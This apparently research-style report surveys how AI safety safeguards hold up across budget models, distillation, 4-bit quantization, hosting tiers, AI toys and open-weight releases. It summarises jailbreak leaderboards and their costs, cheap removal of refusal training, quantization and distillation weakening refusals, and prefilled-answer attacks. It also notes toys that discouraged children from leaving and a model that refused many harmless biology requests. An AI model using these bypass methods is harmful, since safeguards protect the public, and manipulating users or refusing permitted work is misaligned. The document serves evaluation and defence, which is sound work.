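Carmakers face a much milder version of this problem. NHTSA estimated that adding a rear camera to a car without a screen would cost up to $142. That is 0.3% of the price of a $50,000 car and 0.6% of the price of the $24,550 Mazda 3. (This too is only an illustration, because it compares a 2014 cost estimate with 2026 prices.) A cheap new car costs about half as much as an average one, so a fixed-cost part takes up about twice the share of its price. A cheap AI model can cost a twentieth as much as a flagship, so a fixed-cost check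 would take up 20 times the share. On the other hand, no car part has become 29 times cheaper in about a year.

Each model needs its own probe, which adds a one-off training cost. Probes may also work less well on small models, because a probe can only use information the guarded model has computed about a conversation, and a small model may well compute less that is useful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that classifiers that reused a large model's internal activity coped especially well with unfamiliar attacks, and they attributed this to the model's size.

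### Does a small model have room for safety training?

Safeguards may weaken in a smaller model because it has fewer parameters, and it uses them for grammar, facts and reasoning as well as for refusals. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* that safety training therefore has to compete for limited capacity.

The evidence that a model's size affects its safety is weak. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran five common safety and bias tests on 26 open-weight models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Scores didn't rise or fall consistently with size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models did better on a test of social bias, but the two smallest versions of GPT-2 beat the larger ones on a test of compliance with regulations and company policies.

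The tests also work badly on very small models. An automated judge gives 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything it can't classify, including nonsense. A model that refuses half of all dangerous requests and helps with the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that answers every request with gibberish. The second model is harmless only because it can't yet give useful answers. Shaik and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially depending on how they treated unclear answers.

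Small models can learn to refuse harmful requests. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then had software generate attacks aimed at each model's current weaknesses, score the answers and retrain the model on the results, with no human labelling. On a set of attack prompts, the retrained models scored 41.2% better for safety than the models without safety training, and 17.1% better than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples. The automated method used as little as an eleventh as much data as the human-labelled training.

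This suggests that a developer with a small budget can afford decent refusal training. Haiku 5.5 and Luna also support this, because they refuse about as reliably as their companies' flagship models, although Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the two models' sizes. The method may not beat the safety training that the stripped models originally had, because the comparison starts after that training was removed.

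### Distillation

In distillation, researchers call the large model the "teacher" and the small one the "student". The student's parameters shift towards whatever the training examples reward. If the examples are all recipes and summaries, none rewards refusing, and the student can lose refusals it already had. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that developers usually check students for ability and not for whether safety traits have carried over, so they may not notice the loss.

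Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), using three teacher-student pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The students had 2 to 3 billion parameters and had already learned to refuse. They were trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of the experiment included the usual chat markers, which separate the user's words from the model's, and the other used plain text.

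| Student and test | Harmful compliance before | After distillation with chat markers | After distillation on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

A seemingly minor formatting choice can evidently determine how much of a model's safety training survives. Every student trained with chat markers became much more willing to help with harmful requests. When trained on plain text, Qwen barely changed and Gemma changed only a little, but students trained this way also improved less at following ordinary instructions. In a further test on Llama and Gemma, harmful compliance stayed close to its starting level when the teacher and student used different formats.

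Training a student model on refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three small models on those answers. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, the jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. The rise for Llama 3 8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant across repeat runs.

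About a third of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed the edges of a harmful topic, without becoming harmful, instead of simply refusing. The researchers suspected that the small models had learned to discuss such topics without learning where to stop. When they removed these borderline examples, the damage to safety shrank, and two of the models ended up safer than they had started. All three models had also become worse at arithmetic problems, and they remained worse after the examples were removed.

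*SafeSteer* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its teacher was a model altered to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The paper reports that the student picked up the teacher's safety behavior but still answered a set of 805 harmless instructions normally.

So distillation doesn't have to damage safety training, but a developer who distills a model only for ability risks weakening it. These experiments also stop after distillation. A careful company would then train the small model to refuse harmful requests and test the result, as OpenAI and Anthropic can do. Safety losses are more likely when someone distills a model for a narrow task and releases it without this further training and testing.

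### Quantization

Quantization to 4 bits rounds each of a model's parameters to one of 16 values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size. Each parameter changes only slightly, and the model usually remains almost as capable. Refusals may be more fragile than general ability, because they depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. A small change there can turn "I can't" into "Sure", or the reverse.

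Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited six models in 51 combinations of model and format, and found that the effect on refusals depended strongly on the format. Among 11 copies made with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven, while the quality of their ordinary answers held steady or improved. A company that checked only the quality of the answers would have approved all seven. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. In a family of formats common on home computers, refusal rates shifted by less than 3 points at 5 bits or more.

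Other studies find smaller effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters and showed that part of the apparent damage came from the measuring method. Many studies count refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the first phrase list the paper tried found only a third of the refusals that human readers identified. With a corrected list, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits, though one model, SmolLM2 1.7B, lost 18.5 points. After calibration against human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was 2.6 points. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal, which found 4-bit copies of most models about as safe as the originals.

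Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. The study registered its main tests in advance and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies:

- Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious. It complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.
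- Qwen 2.5 3B became less safe when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Human labels suggested a larger rise, but with a wide margin of error.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then made random changes to the two affected models, equal in size to the rounding errors. These changes pushed behavior in both directions and averaged out to almost nothing. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each copy. This would explain why two audits can disagree about the same model. Refusals fell by 21 points in Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B, while Kaya's GPTQ copy became slightly more cautious. The two studies used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

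None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, so people with enough memory to run an 8-bit copy can avoid most of the risk. For 4-bit copies, the only reliable approach is to run the same safety test on the copy and the original. That costs little compared with training a model, but the person who makes the copy has to think to do it.

### Free and paid access to the same model

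Some companies offer both free and paid access to the same open-weight model. If the free version ran at lower precision or with fewer filters, people who couldn't pay would get weaker protection from a model with the same name. Failure-First, a research project on AI failures, tested for this gap by comparing free and paid answers to the same harmful prompts.

Failure-First's *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026) reports its clearest gap for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose free version complied with 12 of 18 matched prompts while the paid version complied with 3. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but 18 prompts is a very small test. The paid version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b complied more often than the free one, at 77.8% versus 36.1%. Two of the seven models showed this reversed pattern, and the difference between free and paid versions across all seven was not statistically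 significant (p = 0.23).

Failure-First also withdrew an early finding that the free version of Llama 3.3 70B complied more often than the paid version. In 29 of the 45 cases where only the free version seemed to comply, the paid version had returned an error or an empty answer rather than a refusal. With those cases removed, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The project suggests quantization, missing system prompts and missing filters as possible causes, but it had no access to the companies' setups. Its data suggest that two services offering the same model can differ a great deal in what they refuse, and that customers can't tell from the price which one is safer. The data don't support the claim in the project's title that safety is a paid feature.

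## Do developers with weak safeguards copy those with strong ones?

Some developers with weak safeguards copy stronger ones, but late and incompletely. The defenses used in the most secure models are largely public knowledge. Yet in July 2026, testers estimated that an attacker could find a reliable jailbreak for Google's or xAI's flagship model for under $300. They found no reliable jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. xAI has since replaced its safeguards and risen from the bottom of one security ranking to near the top, so a company can catch up quickly once it decides to.

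### One set of attacks on four flagships

The testers work for FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues built 1,500 attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

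FAR.AI tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. It first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on another 24, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). An attacker can reuse such a jailbreak for most requests in that domain.

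| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost of a successful attack is roughly the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that work. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. For the other two models, FAR.AI could calculate only a statistical lower bound on the cost. In Grok's weakest domain, cyberattacks, the cost was $24.

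These costs are in API credits, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which features FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. A model with more expensive tokens costs more to attack even if its safeguards are no better, so the counts are a fairer comparison than the dollar figures.

Passing FAR.AI's test does not prove that Fable 5 and Sol are secure. The test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and tries again, and Gleave says it was deliberately not the hardest possible. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its own testing. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In under 12 hours, each produced a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini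 and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

FAR.AI's scoring is imperfect too. When people checked 600 answers, they found the automated judge had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successful. The judge also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But these errors are much too small to explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

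All four models were their companies' premium products, so the difference lies in the developer rather than the tier. Tests of cheaper models point the same way. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, scores models out of 100 for resistance to common attacks. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave the old budget model Haiku 4.5 a score of 97.40 in August 2026, close to Fable 5's 98.01. Grok 4.5, added that month, ranked last. By this measure, Anthropic's cheapest model was far more resistant to attack than xAI's flagship.

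Budget models differ just as much from one another. In a test of six reported by gentic.news, an automated attacker spent $10.21 to break an agent running on Haiku 4.5 and $1.15 to break one running on GPT-5.4 Nano. Agents running on the models from Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI cost between $0.52 and $0.87 to break.

### What xAI and Google did next

xAI had already fixed part of the problem before July. FAR.AI's expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, though, the newer model had about as many as the old one or more.

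The company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.7 less than eight weeks after FAR.AI published its results. In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI promises "an entirely new safeguard stack". F5 Labs' scores suggest that something changed, since Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July and Grok 4.7 scored 93.31 in a later ranking, placing third, just behind Haiku 5.5. Grok 4.7's input price is a fifth of Fable 5.1's, so a company can evidently sell a well-defended model cheaply.

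FAR.AI may not have prompted xAI's new safeguards. It sent developers an unredacted report before publication, but xAI's announcement doesn't mention it, and eight weeks is a short time to build safeguards from scratch. The release came 16 months after Anthropic first put its classifiers on Opus 4, which is about as long as the 17 months Anthropic took to extend them to its own cheapest model. This comparison is rough, because xAI hasn't described its new safeguards.

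Hosted safeguards may not stay as strong as they were at launch, because a provider can loosen them as easily as it can tighten them. SecureBio regularly reruns its BioTIER biology test, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of dangerous requests in early October but only about 80% a month later, because fewer requests were blocked outside the model.

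Google, by contrast, has added protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 46% to 74% between two SecureBio runs, and nearly all the refusals in the later run came from a classifier rather than from the model. SecureBio saw this change while writing a paper that came out in July, so Google had probably begun adding protection before the leaderboard appeared. Google still trails OpenAI. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security-testing company Gray Swan, a single jailbreak attempt for help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for biological weapons are 6.2% and 2.9%.

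### What developers can copy

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known jailbreaks that every frontier model should withstand. Failing shows that a model's developer hasn't adopted defenses its competitors already use, though a model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI says that for each weakness it found, another company's product already has a defense.

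Published papers describe most of these defenses. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and internal activity, filtering both requests and answers, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers in detail, and Google researchers have published work on probes for Gemini. Google must therefore have had the basic knowledge when FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards.

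A developer that can't build a classifier can download one. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy as input and classify whether a piece of text breaks it. A company can change the policy without retraining the models. Meta has offered its Llama Guard classifiers since 2023, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba have released similar tools. Training data is available too, including NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, which has 34,248 samples of conversations with AI models, sorted into 12 hazard categories.

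Free classifiers remove most of the one-off cost of building a safeguard, but not the cost of running it on each query. Even the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion parameters, so running it on every exchange could cost more than running a small chatbot. OpenAI also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that wants to block help with biological weapons also needs the expertise to write a policy that separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

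Shared tests can help developers with weak safeguards copy those with strong ones. In *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues sort biology topics into those open to everyone, those for verified researchers, and those a model should discuss only with specially vetted experts. They want developers to adopt a common minimum so that attackers can't get from one model what another refuses to provide. Other developers can run the test, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing so with all 542 prompts.

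Safety policies have also spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by March 2025, 18 months after the first appeared. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change companies. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, but a move between two companies with strong safeguards does little for developers with weak ones.

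Customers can push developers with weak safeguards to improve if they can compare products. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index to help them do so. The index gives models credit for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists NVIDIA and Microsoft as partners in the accompanying risk list. Such an index could work much like crash-test ratings and have the same weakness, because buyers gain little from safeguards that protect strangers. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard when they buy AI, which would give even developers indifferent to safety a commercial reason to meet it.

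### What is harder to copy

Published papers don't include the attacks used to find weaknesses. Developers and testers keep these private, partly to stop criminals from using them and partly to prevent other models from being trained on the test questions. FAR.AI gives developers its full report, which helps, but each company still has to attack its own system repeatedly. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes to people who attack models in its contests.

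OpenAI's preparation of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the work involved. The company gave SecureBio early access to several versions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, the checks meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. The version with full safeguards refused every time, so an ordinary user would never have noticed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the classifiers. A company that copied only the classifiers would have had no second layer of protection if they failed.

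Monitoring requires people to investigate suspicious accounts and respond to new jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A competitor can skip some of that work by reading the results, but it still needs a team.

A developer that copies strong safeguards also has to accept some wrong refusals. At the end of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of BioTIER's dangerous requests but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones, many of which are deliberately close to the boundary. A week later it answered 56.7%, with almost no loss of protection. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97% of the harmless requests throughout. Anthropic has been willing to annoy biologists while it improves its classifiers. xAI advertises low refusal rates for legitimate work, so copying Anthropic's early approach would have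 meant giving up one of its selling points.

### Is the gap closing?

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices from 0 to 4. The table combines scores from its *AI Safety Index* (2025) with 2026 scores reported by eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Distance behind Anthropic, 2025 | Distance behind Anthropic, 2026 |
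|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved closer to Anthropic, DeepSeek barely moved, and xAI fell much further behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that xAI's capability thresholds don't determine whether the company releases a model, so xAI had copied the form of a safety policy but not its limits on releases.

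The index is a poor guide to safeguards alone, because it also grades governance, transparency and plans for much more powerful AI. The panel considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before Grok 4.7 came out. xAI has probably closed much of the gap in jailbreak resistance since then.

Anthropic's score barely changed, which also made it easier for other companies to catch up. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. So copying can lower standards as well as raise them, because if a company will pause only when its rivals do, the least careful rival can keep it from pausing.

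### AI toys and other products built on strong models

A company with no safety team can still get strong safeguards by paying to use another developer's well-protected model, but much of that protection can be lost in the final product. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, by Murray, Cross and colleagues at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports tests of several toys with chatbots inside. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It discussed sexual topics with the testers and explained how to light matches.

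OpenAI's refusal training still applied when the child used the toy, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4o for a general audience. Instructions for lighting a match, which are harmless to an adult, are dangerous to a four-year-old. OpenAI also offers developers a free filter for harmful text, but a toymaker has to choose to use it.

AI companies bar young children from their chatbots but often let developers build products for them, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. PIRG signed up for developer access at Google, OpenAI and xAI and met "no substantive vetting". It then built simulated teddy bears on three platforms in under 15 minutes, as Gadget Review reported in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. More than two dozen toys on sale online were marketed as running on leading models.

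OpenAI's customer was the toymaker, so its account monitoring covered the child only indirectly. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, so monitoring had apparently not led it to act sooner. Another toymaker, Alilo, advertised an OpenAI model, but OpenAI saw no traffic from it, so a toy's advertising may not identify the right model maker.

Toymakers therefore write most of the instructions that make an adult chatbot suitable for children. PIRG found that some companies had written such instructions, but that the instructions varied in effectiveness and sometimes failed completely (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). When testers said they had to go, two toys also discouraged them from leaving.

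FoloToy paused sales of its chatbot-powered bear, Kumma, then resumed them. By December 2025, the bear no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

But the fix came only because an outside group had bought the toy and talked to it. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, advised parents to keep AI toys away from children under five. Model makers could do more before a toy goes on sale by asking every new developer whether its product is for children and what it has done to protect them. This would be much simpler than the vetting Anthropic already does of organizations that want Claude Mythos 5.2.

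## What happens to safeguards when a model's weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the model's safeguards are not included, and users can remove the refusal training that is. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives protection that is much harder to undo, although the best evidence for this comes from small models and one subject, biology. Dangerous abilities also spread quickly. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) released four to seven months earlier.

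### Which safeguards come with the download

The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also gave vetted security partners two weeks to test the model before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then published the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. Anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers gets the trained refusals but not Z.ai's screening and monitoring systems.

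| Safeguard | What happens to it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Applies to every copy, but a user can supply the missing material |
| Refusal training | Applies to every copy until someone removes it |
| Classifiers | Work only where a host or user installs them |
| Account monitoring and identity checks | Work only on services that choose to run them |
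| Later fixes | Reach only the people who download the new version |

Removing refusals is cheap and doesn't have to make a model much less capable. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, for under $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general ability.

Only one person has to remove the safeguards from each open-weight model, because anyone can share the altered copy. With a closed model, the provider may notice a jailbreak and block it.

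### How soon dangerous abilities arrive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, gives results for two open models on two kinds of test.

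The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

In the second kind of test, the model must attack a simulated computer network without human help. On one network, "The Last Ones", a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

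| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. From internal tests, it had estimated a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

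AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model had lost track of a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its setup for them.

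AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its July figures whether open models would repeat the latest jump in ability. Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest gains it had ever measured. An open model has since caught up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that open models' lag has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

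Other estimates fall in the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Barry used Epoch AI's combined cyber score to estimate GLM-5.3's lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, while CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with a model six months older. The lag depends on the test, but by all of these estimates defenders have less than a year.

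The open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

Hacking ability can therefore reach a freely downloadable model in about four months, the time OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards took to reach its budget model, Luna.

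### How much the open models refused

GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, The Next Web reported in August 2026. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A criminal may well find a model that is six months behind but always helps more useful than a better one that refuses.

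CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose and tried each with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome.

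The two tests' results are easier to reconcile if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that sound malicious. SaferAI's tasks probably didn't, and a real attacker doesn't have to state a criminal purpose. Such refusals will stop careless or impulsive people but not many competent attackers.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

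CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, so its results apply to the model anyone can download, not to Z.ai's own service. CAISI left the refusal training in place. A user who removed that training would presumably get answers to the openly malicious requests too.

GLM-5.2 did much better against prompt injection. None of 31 publicly available attacks made it act against its user, and it resisted CAISI's automated attacker for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the US closed models. This resistance protects users, so they have no reason to remove it, whereas the people whom refusals are meant to stop have a strong reason to remove refusals. Publishing the weights therefore does much less damage to safeguards that benefit the user than to those that benefit other people.

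Later open models were more capable but showed little sign of better safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. It was still well behind the best closed models at building attacks on Chrome. None of its 41 attempts allowed it to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41.

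GLM-5.3's refusals seem easy to get around even when nobody has removed them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison may favor Claude. But it fits what the government testers found with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

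An experiment with the Firefox browser shows what such a model can do. Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox's security flaws before the updates reach users, so an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to GLM-5.3. For six recent Firefox releases, the model built attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely opened a web page. It did this without human help, using about $1,000 of computing.

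### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that has learned how to make a weapon and been trained not to explain it still has the knowledge in its weights. An attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which is much more work.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtering training data as a safeguard against biological threats. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might be dangerous, then a classifier to decide which of them to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

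The researchers tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that someone would need to make a weapon, instead of asking about weapons directly. Because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the options, they also had the models complete statements without seeing the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge hardly suffered.

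They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it begins a harmful answer. The two methods worked about equally well against someone who could only send the models questions. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the task was to complete a statement.

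Filtering had a much larger advantage against people who could alter the weights. Earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about as much text as 2,000 books. An attacker with enough text, computing power and patience might still succeed, but it would cost far more than the $200 it took to remove Llama's refusals.

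A filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it, for example through a search tool. Many people now run models as agents with web access, so an agent could look up some of what its developer left out. Filtering still helps when the information is hard to find, or when using it takes an understanding of the subject that a few documents can't provide.

Filtering training data also works much less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove a good deal of virology and still have an excellent coding assistant, but attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing one. Models also pick up hacking skills through practice, which filtering documents would not prevent. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly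 as good at hacking* (2026).

These experiments also don't show whether filtering works on the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much more capable model may be able to use the biology it did learn to work out the missing facts.

The developer also has to decide on filtering before training begins, because filtering the data later means training the model again. OpenAI filtered material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. But a company that hopes to sell its model to biologists has a reason to filter as little as possible.

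### Safeguards run by hosting companies

Few people can run the most capable open models at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even a 4-bit copy needs about 160 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the news site TechInformed, and a 4-bit copy would need about 1.4 terabytes. Most users therefore rent access from a company that has the hardware.

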